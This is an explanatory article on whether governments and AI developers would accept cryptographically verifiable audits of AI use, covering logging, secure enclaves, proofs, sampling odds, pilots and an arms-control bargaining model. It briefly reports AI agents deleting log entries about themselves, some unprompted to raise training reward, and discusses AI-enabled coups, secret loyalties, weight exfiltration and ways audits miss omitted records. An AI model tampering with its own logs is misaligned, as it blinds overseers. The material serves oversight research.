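# Would governments and AI developers accept cryptographically verifiable audits of how they use AI?

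## What a verifiable audit of AI use is, and who would have to accept it

A verifiable audit of AI use, or use audit, is a check by an outside party on what people told an AI system to do and what the system then did. Cryptography and special hardware let the auditor answer a specific question, such as whether anyone used the system to track opposition politicians last month, without reading the rest of the record, which may hold trade secrets, private data or military plans. The idea draws on financial auditing and arms treaty inspections. Most of it still exists as designs, prototypes and commercial products built for other purposes.

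Such an audit needs the cooperation of the organisation that runs the machines. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that satellite images give a rough idea of a data centre's size but not of what its chips are computing, and that spying is not a reliable way to find out. In the cases that matter most, the organisation is a leading AI company, a government or an army, all of which are used to deciding for themselves what outsiders may see.

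### Why outsiders would want to check the orders

Much AI safety research deals with alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what the people in charge of them intend. Solving it would still leave the danger that a system's principal (the person or body whose instructions it follows) orders it to do harm.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, considers the extreme case, in which someone uses AI to seize a state. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to obey. AI systems that replaced these people and obeyed one leader would remove that check. The leader could be a head of state, a military official or the chief executive of an AI company. Solving alignment would not prevent this, because a well-aligned system might be aligned to one person. In one of the report's scenarios, an army under pressure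 from a rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict.

Forethought's remedies include logs of how people inside AI projects use their own systems, and disclosure to trusted outsiders of who is using AI, for what, and with how much computing power. They also include training models to refuse bad requests, though Forethought doubts that refusals are enough. Preparing a coup can look like lobbying, and finding a flaw in software is the first step both to fixing it and to exploiting it. Requests that look harmless one at a time may form a pattern across a few hundred. Logs could also help catch an executive who tells the current generation of models to build a secret loyalty into the next one, since a full log would include that instruction.

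The coup scenarios require AI far more capable than what existed when the report came out in April 2025, and most of them also require AI to be deeply embedded in governments and armies. People who doubt these scenarios may still want to check the orders given to AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions disinformation and cyberattacks as large AI operations that would be run out of public view, so an inspector who tested only a company's public products would miss them.

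Existing rules mostly attach to the training of AI models rather than their use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three regimes that single out powerful models by the computing power used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. None of the three attaches a duty to inference, which means running a finished model to do work. The AI Act does cover systems that a company uses only internally, with narrow exceptions, but Ansari finds that the practical details of those duties are undeveloped for individual uses.

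### Use audits, model evaluations and training checks

In AI policy, "audit" can mean several different checks, and a company that welcomes one may refuse another. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, treats the properties of a training run, the results of evaluations and the uses of a system at inference as separate things to verify.

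A model evaluation measures what a model can do, or tends to do, by giving it test questions. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a verifiable version, in which the model, the test code and the test data go into protected hardware. The hardware runs the safety tests and publishes a proof that the score came from exactly those files. Outsiders learn the score without seeing the model.

A training check concerns how the developer made the model. For instance, an inspector might re-run the training between two saved checkpoints and see whether the result matches what the developer declared.

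A use audit examines how a finished model is used. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes something close to one. Its design lets a public body that uses AI to help judge grant applications show which model it ran and under which system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every request). A full use audit would also cover whatever else officials asked the system to do.

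Good results on one check do not guarantee good results on another. An official could tell a model to compile a list of journalists to investigate even if its training history shows no problems and it passed every safety test. Tests may show that the public version of the model refuses such requests, but the developer may also keep a version without the refusals for internal work, which those tests do not cover.

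*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) divides existing cryptographic proof systems in a similar way, into those about inference, those about each step of training, and those about some property of the training as a whole. Proofs about inference are the closest to a use audit, but they certify only that a particular model produced a particular output from a given input. A use audit also needs a rule about which inputs people may give the model, and a way to test the input against that rule.

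### The basic terms

The *prover* is the party that wants to show it is keeping a rule, and the *verifier* is the party that checks. Baker and colleagues take both terms from computer security. A prover can be a company or a government, and a verifier can be a government body or a third party. When two states bind themselves to the same rule, each has to be both prover and verifier.

A *cryptographic commitment* is a short string that fixes a record at a given time without revealing it. Suppose a ministry keeps a log of every instruction its staff give to an AI system. Each night it runs the log through a one-way function, which turns any text into a short string, and gives the string to an auditor. The auditor cannot work out the log from the string. The ministry would mix in some random data so that nobody can guess a short entry and test the guess. If the ministry later shows the auditor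 the log, the auditor repeats the calculation, and the string will be different if even one word has changed. Harack and colleagues explain that a prover can commit to many pieces of data and the verifier can then choose a very small fraction to inspect, so the prover can provide assurance about a lot of data while disclosing little of it.

A commitment gives no evidence about orders that someone kept out of the log. To rule out such omissions, the audit needs *completeness*, meaning that the log contains every use it is meant to cover. Completeness is much harder to show, because it requires proving that no such use is missing.

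A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a chip that runs code on data the machine's operator cannot read. The industry sells this as confidential computing, and Nvidia has built it into recent generations of its AI chips. In *attestation*, the hardware issues a signed statement of which code it is running, so that someone far away can check that nobody has swapped the program. On Nvidia's H100 chip, this statement depends on secret keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Microsoft already sells a service that runs a language model inside protected hardware, under a public policy listing the approved versions of the model and its system prompt.

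How much to trust the hardware depends on who might attack it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for work of low to medium sensitivity, such as commercial models, but would not rely on it for state secrets, because its designers did not plan for attacks by a determined great power.

A *zero-knowledge proof* serves a related purpose but relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. It shows that a statement about hidden data is true, such as "every request in this log passed the filter," without revealing anything else about the data. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) proposes that companies give auditors such proofs about their models and inputs to help them decide whether the company meets a regulation. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a related proof for customers, who cannot otherwise see whether a provider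 has substituted a cheaper model for the one they paid for. Anyone with an ordinary computer could check that an answer came from the promised model and settings, within small tolerances. The proof would keep the provider's own prompts hidden and would not show whether they were proper.

A full use audit would combine these tools. Commitments would fix the record as people use the system, and a later check would run on the true record in an environment that neither side can see into.

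### Three parties that would face the audit

An audit could cover a developer's internal use of its own strongest models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies may build up, for internal use, abilities that have so far belonged to states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that states have. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models inside the company. The verifier could be a regulator or an independent evaluator, and the developer would mainly fear exposing its trade secrets.

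*A government using AI at home or in its military.* The verifier might be a court, a legislative committee or an independent inspector. When security rules out publication, Forethought proposes still giving the information to several trusted parties, including legislators from all the major political parties. This case is difficult because the prover can often rewrite the rules. A government that comes to dislike an audit may be able to repeal the law behind it or classify the work, and Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards. Rules on AI-enabled weapons are even harder to verify, and Harack and colleagues rate the prospects as very limited today and limited after five years of serious effort.

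An audit may have to satisfy a state facing a rival state, and the United States and China are the obvious pair. Each would want to know, for example, that the other is not using civilian data centres for military purposes, and neither would trust the other's word or, probably, the other's chips. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) grades audits of AI companies by how much confidence they justify. Its top grade is for findings that hold up even when a rich and motivated party does its best to cheat, and it gives US-China verification as a reason to have such a grade.

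Current tools do not reach that standard. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference. Fifteen use technology already in commercial production, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI system itself and wants to evade the rule. Harack and colleagues think states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree widely about the hardware this would take, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

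All three parties face what Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that shows compliance can also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit. The trade-off gets worse the more an inspector learns beyond whether the party complied. A check that revealed only compliance might avoid the trade-off altogether, which is the main reason to think cryptography could make inspections easier to accept. Some governments may still resent any outside check as meddling in their domestic affairs.

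The roles can also overlap. A developer that sells AI to an army may hold the records of how the army uses it, in which case an audit of the developer is also partly an audit of the state.

### What counts as accepting it

"Would they accept it?" has at least four different answers, because acceptance comes in degrees and each costs the prover more than the last.

The easiest degree of acceptance is agreeing in principle, by signing a declaration or telling a legislature that verification is a good idea. Installing the system takes money and engineering time, and may slow the machines down, but it exposes little as long as the prover uses it only on trial data or routine work. Letting the audit run on sensitive work is riskier, because a flaw in the hardware could leak something important and a true finding could embarrass the people who gave the orders. The last degree is staying in after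 a bad finding, when the prover has every reason to dispute the method, shut the verifier out or move the work somewhere the audit does not cover. Nobody can observe this in advance, and a prover that has never had a bad finding may not know how it would react.

Chief executives of frontier AI companies have committed to hosting embedded assessors, outside evaluators with access much like an employee's. They have agreed only in principle, and to a check that relies more on people than on cryptography. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic went beyond a pledge by running a joint demonstration. Harack describes how the participants inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, with each side's data hidden from the other. This showed that the method works and that a leading developer will try it, but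 it did not commit anyone to opening the log of their own most sensitive instructions.

Most public examples go about as far as agreement in principle or an installed system. There is little evidence so far, and arms control, where inspectors have worked at military sites, may be more encouraging than the short history of AI. Stronger evidence of acceptance would be a developer or government letting an audit cover work it cared about, and especially continuing the audit after an unfavorable result.

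## Stating what the audit proves and what it still reveals

To decide whether to accept a use audit, a government or company needs to know what the audit would prove and what it would reveal. Suppose an interior ministry runs AI agents, which use tools such as databases and email to carry out tasks in several steps. Its staff give them about 200,000 tasks a month. The law forbids using the agents to profile opposition politicians. An auditor who answers to parliament wants to check compliance every month, but the ministry will not let outsiders read the tasks, many of which concern police operations and informants.

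The two sides first agree on a test for whether a task breaks the rule. A recorder then logs every task, and each night the ministry sends the auditor a cryptographic commitment to the day's log. At the end of the month, the auditor picks tasks at random. The ministry loads those entries into a secure enclave, or into a data centre that both sides guard, where the agreed program applies the test and outputs only a pass or a fail.

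### Turning the rule into a test

Someone has to define profiling before a program can check for it. The test might flag any task in which an agent gathers personal information about a person on a list of opposition members and candidates from two or more sources. That would catch a file on a shadow minister's debts and travel. It would also catch a civil servant preparing the minister for a debate with the same person, unless the test exempted speeches and votes. It would miss a file on the shadow minister's husband, or on the leader of a protest movement that has not yet registered as a party.

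A rule such as "no abuse of power" is much further from anything a program can apply. *AudAgent* (2025), a tool for checking whether AI agents follow their own privacy policies, shows how much detail is required. It describes each handling of data by the item collected, the conditions of collection, the purpose, the recipients and how long the data is kept, then checks whether the policy permits that combination. The comparison remains difficult even when the tool has interpreted the policy correctly. "Abuse of power" has no such components. Somebody would have to replace it with specific acts, such as opening a tax inquiry into a named critic without a case number, and would in effect be deciding what the law means. The audit would then check for only those acts. Baker and colleagues make the broader point that verifying a technical rule doesn't show whether the rule serves the policy behind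 it.

The program could use a language model to judge what each task was for. Cankaya proposes such AI inspectors in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because purpose is hard to define in code. Cankaya also recommends keeping old records so that better software can screen them later. Anyone cheating would then have to guess what future software will miss. The ministry may like this less, since it would have to store its secrets for years and could never treat a pass as final.

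Officials who know the exact test can word their requests to avoid it. But if the auditor hides the test, the ministry cannot be sure that the test code will not leak ministry secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution in which one side may black out parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data anywhere.

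### Recording and committing

A useful log entry has to include who gave the task, what they asked for, which tools the agent used and what those tools returned. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether an action is logged from whether the entry has enough detail to reconstruct it. If the log records that an agent searched the population register but omits the name it searched for, the auditor can't use the entry to check for profiling, even though every action was logged.

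The nightly commitment is what *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) calls binding, so it proves that the log the enclave reads in April is the same log the ministry committed to on a given night in March. It does not prove that the log was accurate that night, because the ministry could have edited it during the day, before the commitment. Committing every minute would leave less time for such edits.

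More frequent commitments also leak more information. An auditor who receives a string every minute can see when the ministry is busy, and a surge at three in the morning suggests a police operation. The number of entries leaks too, because the auditor needs it to sample them. The ministry can add dummy entries to make every day's total the same, but if half the entries are dummies, the auditor has to draw twice as many to check the same number of real tasks. Delays are easier to disguise. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a proof system for the later stages of training, makes every proof take a fixed length of time, which removed the remaining timing signal in its tests. Cankaya's design has the ministry's own equipment forward the commitments in batches or at random moments.

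The auditor also needs evidence that the logged answers really came from the logged requests. Otherwise the ministry could substitute an innocent question and answer for the real ones. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a suitable check, originally developed to catch thieves who smuggle a model out of a data centre by hiding pieces of it in ordinary replies. A separate server runs the request again with the same random seed and measures how plausible each piece of the recorded answer is. Small rounding differences between chips prevent an exact match, so the method allows some slack. On a model with 30 billion parameters, that slack left so little room for hidden data that theft would take at least 200 times as long. Some methods need less computation because they compare only traces of the model's internal state,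 but Rinberg and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator could write any text and compute matching traces afterwards.

Storage should not be a serious obstacle. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for auditing commercial AI providers at random, needs about one kilobyte of extra records per token (a word or part of a word), even for the largest open models. If an average ministry task uses 5,000 tokens, the records would take up about a terabyte a month, which fits on one ordinary disk.

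### Running the test where neither side can look

The ministry needs to know that its secrets stay inside the enclave, and the auditor needs to know that the agreed program ran. Trask and colleagues explain that attestation serves both sides because each can build the same software from published code and compare it with the chip's signed statement before sending any data.

This assumes that the operator and the chip manufacturer do not work together against the user. The lowest layers of software are also closed, so both sides have to trust Intel or AMD. And attestation can confirm that the agreed program is running, but not that the program is sound. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports a review of an enclave system that lets AI summarise private messages without Meta being able to read them. The security firm found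 28 problems, eight severe enough that an attacker might have bypassed the privacy guarantees.

Harack and colleagues propose that parties who trust no common chip maker build and guard a neutral data centre together. The prover's machines produce commitments as they work. Later the prover brings the true data to the neutral site, where a computer checks the data against the commitments and runs the verifier's secret tests. The commitments can come from security features already present in leading AI chips, or from devices on the network cables that record all traffic. The network version relies on mature technology, but nobody yet knows how hard or expensive it would be at scale. Cankaya adds a safeguard for the checking. The prover, the verifier and a third party each supply a computer, all three computers receive the same data, and no verdict leaves the site until their results match.

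That is probably more than a domestic audit needs. A commercial enclave may be good enough for a parliamentary auditor checking a ministry, though an interior ministry may have an intelligence service to help it attack the enclave.

Even a bare pass or fail reveals some information. Twelve answers a year to the same question reveal very little, but an auditor who could rewrite the test each month might ask about one named informant. An auditor could also learn from outages. If the auditor supplied the equipment, it could be built to crash whenever it reads a certain name, and the auditor would learn one fact from each crash. Cankaya suggests agreeing in advance on how many faults to tolerate before starting an investigation. The ministry can exploit outages too. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the host's one special power is to turn the enclave off. A ministry that sees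 an awkward entry in the sample could do so and blame the electricity supply, so the rules have to require the ministry to explain any missing answer.

The closest working precedent for checking use is Google's study of what people do with its Recorder app, described in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025). With the user's permission, the phone sends encrypted transcripts to an enclave, where a language model sorts them by topic. Google receives only totals, with enough random noise added that no single user can change them much. Outsiders can inspect the code. The ministry audit could borrow nearly all of this except the noise, which would hide a single forbidden task as well as it hides a single user. To catch rare violations, an audit must let a single task change the result, so it cannot offer the same degree of privacy.

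### How much a random sample can find

The auditor should choose the sample after the commitments are submitted, so that the ministry cannot alter the chosen entries. If a share *p* of the logged tasks breaks the rule and the auditor checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a sample of 3,000 from the ministry's monthly log, the formula gives these results.

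| What officials did that month | Violations in the log | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Updated files on 50 politicians every week | 200 (1 in 1,000) | about 95% |
| Compiled files on 20 politicians once | 20 (1 in 10,000) | about 26% |
| Compiled two files before an election | 2 (1 in 100,000) | about 3% |
| Did any of this on a system with no recorder | 0 | 0% |

Sampling is good at detecting a standing programme of misuse but likely to miss an occasional favour for the minister. Repeating the audit helps somewhat. If officials compile two files every month, a year of audits has about a 30% chance of catching at least one. That might deter them, since Cankaya points out that a cheat who needs to stay hidden has to succeed every time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of two violations in a single month, the auditor would need to check about 155,000 of the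 200,000 tasks, so sampling would save little work.

Those figures assume that the test never makes a mistake. If it detects only half of the real violations, the 95% in the top row falls to 78%. False alarms are worse for the ministry. A test that wrongly flags one innocent task in 1,000 would give an honest ministry a 95% chance of failing each month, and checking the whole log would produce about 200 false alarms. Someone then has to look at the flagged tasks, which is the disclosure the ministry wanted to avoid. Cankaya warns that an agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as cheating, and that deterrence weakens if the prover can dismiss every finding as a fault. An audited party would be wise to read the draft's remedy for this more closely than the cryptography. It is a fixed series of steps, each revealing a little more, that ends in a finding of either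 error or malice.

Randomly sampling tasks can also miss patterns across them. An official could ask for a politician's travel on Monday, property records on Tuesday and family contacts a week later, and each request on its own might not meet the definition of profiling. The auditor could instead sample officials and test everything each of them asked for in the month. This would find more of these patterns, but every sampled official's complete work would have to go into the enclave.

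### Tasks that never reach the log

Completeness is the weakest point of the design. A passed audit cannot cover an official's use of a private account on a personal laptop, a second copy of the model running without a recorder, or work that the law exempts from logging.

Stronger cryptography on the ministry's own log does not help, as a short proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) shows. Leaving a forbidden action out of the log changes neither the signatures on the remaining entries nor the commitments to them, so they all still verify. A single authentic entry can prove a violation, but proving compliance takes independent records in which any violation would have appeared. The paper cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and false entries. The software running an AI agent kept a hash-chained log of its own work, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one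 before. Checking the chain exposed none of the 28, while a log kept outside that software exposed all of them.

According to *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), ordinary logging systems lose records by accident, and AI agents have deleted entries about themselves, sometimes on request and sometimes unprompted because it raised their reward in training. If one trusted counter numbers every action, a missing number reveals a missing record. Where no such counter exists, the paper adapts a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one log holds 900 actions, another holds 800, and 720 appear in both. The second log recorded 80% of the actions in the first. If it also recorded 80% of all actions, there were about 1,000 in total, and about 20 are in neither log. The method depends on the two logs missing actions independently, and it can fail badly. With only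 two ordinary logs, the estimated range contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs. The method also needed a record of the end state, meaning what the agents had actually changed. An official could still defeat it by deliberately avoiding every log at once.

Much of the technical literature omits a practical option for the ministry case. Some of the most revealing data for profiling people is in tax, police and population registers, which other agencies could run. If those agencies keep their own access logs, the auditor can look for searches that match no task in the AI log. This check would miss profiles built from newspapers and social media.

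Cankaya proposes a physical solution in which recorders on the network cables capture everything that enters or leaves a group of AI machines. The operator has to be able to account for all outgoing traffic, and guards, cameras and inspections ensure that data can't leave any other way. The draft treats the ministry's offence, using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, as the hardest violation to catch.

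Even this covers only the machines that the auditor knows about. Baker and colleagues divide verification into accounting for everything that known data centres do and making sure that there are no hidden ones, and they limit their analysis to operations that use thousands of AI chips for months. An operation that large is difficult to hide, but keeping files on fifty politicians takes perhaps one server, or a subscription under a false name. Use audits may therefore become reliable for large military or research programmes well before they are reliable for the small political abuses that a parliament worries about. The best protection against those abuses may be the people involved. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their layers of verification, and note that these need no new technology, although their value depends on how many people know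 the secret and how loyal they are.

An accurate certificate for the ministry would state only that, of the tasks that passed through the recorder in March, a random sample of 3,000 contained none that the agreed test flags. A minister who announced that the audit had cleared the department of spying on opponents would be greatly overstating this result.

### What the pilots tested

The 2024 demonstration by Anthropic, the UK's AI institute and OpenMined protected no real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests. Both sides reviewed and signed the code, which ran in an Nvidia H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds.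 Computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The team left open whether the timing of messages among many chips could reveal secrets about a larger model.

In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary model, with confidential questions. In one pilot, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had ever processed these prompts. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class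 AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

The protection was weaker than the term "double-blind" suggests. Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge that removing Google's proprietary code from the setup would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI went ahead knowing it could not inspect everything that ran. The enclave was also in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. Google was therefore both a party to the audit and the operator that the enclave was meant to guard against. This may be acceptable for test questions, but a ministry that ran its own cloud and vouched for its own enclave would have trouble persuading an opposition party to trust the audit.

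Both pilots tested models and did not examine what anyone at Anthropic or Google had asked their systems to do. The same setup could process a log of AI use, with the ministry's records replacing the model and the auditor's test replacing the prompts. But the pilots did not test whether an auditor could confirm that a log was complete, because the evaluators supplied every question themselves and knew that none was missing.

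### The price of proof without trusted chips

With zero-knowledge proofs, neither side would have to trust a chip maker, but the proofs are still far too slow for this job. Rinberg and colleagues put the proving time for a model the size of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. At 200 seconds, proving a single 5,000-token task would take more than eleven days. Proving only that a simple filter ran over the log would be much faster, but such a filter is easier to evade, and using a language model as the judge would make the proof slow again. *TensorCommitments* (2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) both describe methods meant to reduce the computation by committing to the model's intermediate results and opening only some of them for inspection.

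In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang also propose using spot checks to verify training. The developer would commit to intermediate results throughout the run, and the auditor would later pick steps at random for the developer to repeat and prove. The researchers estimate that this would add about 2 to 10% to the cost of a large training run, or $2–10 million on a budget of $100 million, mostly from forcing the chips to produce identical results every time. That estimate excludes the cost of generating the proofs. They cite Baker and colleagues for an earlier estimate of about 500,000 times overhead. Nobody has built the system, and the researchers list thirteen open problems and expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models,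 a design common among leading systems, in which only part of the network works on each token. The system also needs a recorder on the network, because otherwise a developer could produce a flawless set of commitments for a training run that never happened, just as a ministry could for a month of imaginary tasks.

Harack and colleagues give the broadest estimate of what states could verify, both now and after five years of serious effort.

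| Kind of agreement between states | Verifiable today | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
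| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" are that the state sharing must be willing to risk misuse. A ban on profiling would fall under the rules on what data centres compute. The ratings are based on a rival state that will go to great lengths to cheat, and the five years begin only when governments start paying for the work. A parliament overseeing its own ministry can reasonably accept less assurance. It could begin now with nightly commitments, a commercial enclave and access logs held by other agencies, as long as it does not treat a passed audit as proof that there was no unrecorded activity.

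## Testing whether both sides would gain from the audit

A ministry or army that could pass an audit of its AI use may still refuse it if the auditor would learn too much or offer too little in return. Arms control negotiators have faced this problem for about a century, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) modeled it mathematically in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

Two rivals who agreed to build fewer weapons could keep the same balance of power and save money, yet such agreements are rare. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in, but that an inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. When this transparency-security trade-off is severe, any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side is too dangerous for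 the other. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races, including Iraq's dispute with the United States after the Gulf War, that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

### The model

One state, A, monitors, and the other, B, may arm. They divide something they both want, such as territory or influence, worth 1 in each period. At the start of a period, A either begins a costly conflict, which ends the game, or offers B a share. Conflict can mean war, sanctions or an arms race. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it then decides whether to invest in arms. If the investment fails, B has to invest again next period for another chance. If it succeeds, A finds out at once and has to offer B more from then on. In an appendix, the results are similar when both states can arm and monitor.

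Without a deal, B stays closed and invests, and A may respond with conflict. In a deal, B promises not to arm and A promises B a larger share. If A's own spies and satellites are good enough, B can stay closed. Otherwise the two sides need an open deal, which is possible only if both of these conditions hold:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W_nB − V_pB)

1 + δW_oA − k + δ[λW_nB + (1 − λ)V_cB] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

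| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a payoff next period is worth compared with the same payoff now | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period of investment produces the new arms | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded | To be found |
| k | Cost to B of investing for one period | 0.05 |
| W_nB | Value of conflict to B once it has the new arms | 16 |
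| W_cA, W_cB | Value of conflict to A and B while B is closed and lacks the new arms | 10 and 8 |
| W_oA, W_oB | The same while B is open to monitoring | Depends on what leaks |
| V_cA, V_cB | What A and B get if they make no deal | 10 and 8 |
| V_pA, V_pB | What A and B get after A catches B cheating: W_oA and W_oB if W_oA is greater than V_cA, otherwise V_cA and V_cB | Depends on what leaks |
| S | The surplus from a deal, 1/(1 − δ) − V_pA − V_pB | Depends on what leaks |

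The first condition keeps B from cheating in secret while the inspectors are still there. The right side is what B expects to gain from one period of cheating. It equals the chance that the arms arrive times how much better off B would be with them than after being caught, minus the cost. The left side is what B expects to lose. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding conflict, and the most A can offer B as a reward. B loses the reward if the arms arrive, or if they don't and A detects the attempt.

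The second condition keeps both sides from breaking the deal openly. Once B has opened up to inspectors, A could use what it learned to start a conflict on better terms in the next period, which is worth δW_oA now. B could shut the inspectors out and arm, which is worth −k + δ[λW_nB + (1 − λ)V_cB]. The 1 is the value of the current period, which is included because B can cheat only after accepting A's offer for that period. The right side is the value of the whole dispute over current and future periods. If the two payoffs from breaking the deal and the 1 add up to more than that, no way of dividing it will satisfy both sides.

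### A worked example

With δ at 0.95, the dispute is worth 20. Conflict gives A 10 and B 8, and destroys the other 2. The new arms would double what B gets from conflict to 16.

Suppose first that monitoring leaks nothing, so the conflict values stay at 10 and 8 when B opens up. The surplus is 2. The right side of the first condition is −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.71, and the left side is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2, so the detection rate τ must be at least 0.30. B would probably have to cheat for many periods, and A would have a 30% chance of detecting it in each one. If B kept investing until it either succeeded or got caught, A would catch it first about 73% of the time.

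Now suppose that opening up reveals some of B's weaknesses.

| | No leakage | Some leakage | More leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of conflict to A while B is open | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Value of conflict to B while B is open | 8 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Surplus S | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Detection needed per period | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Left side of the second condition (limit 20) | 18.81 | 19.76 | 20.71 |
| Is a deal possible? | Yes | Yes | No |

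In the middle column, A has to detect cheating more often because there is less surplus to reward B with. In the last column, even catching every attempt would not help, because A would gain so much from attacking an open B that B could not safely open. The limit in this example is a value to A of about 11.25.

The same reasoning applies to the interior ministry's monthly sample. It has a 95% chance of catching a standing programme of misuse, which is far above both thresholds, but its chance of catching a single batch of twenty files is 26%, which is below the threshold even with no leakage. Both sets of numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the detection rate has to be judged against the violation somebody would want to commit.

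### Why stopping the leak matters so much

Coe and Vaynman prove that if opening up to monitoring does not affect how either side would fare in a conflict, the two sides will always make a deal, and monitoring never has to be perfect. This holds even if B could quickly build a decisive weapon and A would be slow to respond. With good enough monitoring, A would learn of B's cheating as soon as it began and would be no worse off than without a deal. Meanwhile, both sides avoid arming and fighting.

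This result is the strongest theoretical argument for cryptographic audits. An audit that outputs only a pass or a fail is meant to keep W_oA equal to W_cA. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that reveals only whether a state is complying. They think this would avoid the trade-off in principle, but that states may doubt the monitor's impartiality or fear that a rival's spies will infiltrate it. Harack argues that software can do better than human inspectors, who remember what they see, because both sides can read all of a program's code and confirm that it keeps only the information it needs.

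The proof depends on two assumptions that may not hold for AI. One is that periods are too short for B to get far in one. In the worked example, if λ rises above about 0.26, there is no deal even when nothing leaks and A detects every attempt, because A still learns of each attempt one period late. A monthly audit may therefore be too slow for a use of AI that could succeed within weeks. Auditing more often would help but would also leak more.

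The other assumption is that B can make detection as likely as necessary, if need be by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. A cryptographic check on a log cannot do that, because a cheater will choose the route that the audit covers worst. The relevant τ is therefore the chance of catching work on a machine with no recorder, which is zero for the ministry's sampled log. Raising it takes site visits, chip counts or devices on network cables, all of which can reveal much more than a pass or a fail. Harack and colleagues give the example of location. An inspector could check that every chip is where its owner declared it to be, but an army that depends on those chips will not want a rival to know where to strike. They see some hope in hardware that a verifier can monitor closely without being able to locate it. Until something like that exists, cryptography can prevent most of the leak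 from checking the log, but not the leak from checking that the log is complete.

### Costs, rewards and false alarms

The model assumes that monitoring costs nothing, which Coe and Vaynman justify by pointing out that inspectors cost very little compared with weapons and wars. Auditing AI may cost more relative to what it saves, especially if it slows the machines down. If monitoring in the worked example cost 2% of the disputed value in every period, the surplus would fall from 2 to 1.6 and the detection needed would rise from 0.30 to about 0.41, even if the audit leaked nothing.

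In the model, A can also always compensate B by conceding a larger share of whatever they are dividing. In practice, two states could offer each other the same audit, and a government could offer a company a contract or a licence. A company may need less persuading, since Harack expects customers to prefer AI products whose makers can prove good conduct. But some benefits of misusing AI are hard to compensate for. For example, it is unclear what a parliament could give a governing party in exchange for not using AI to stay in office.

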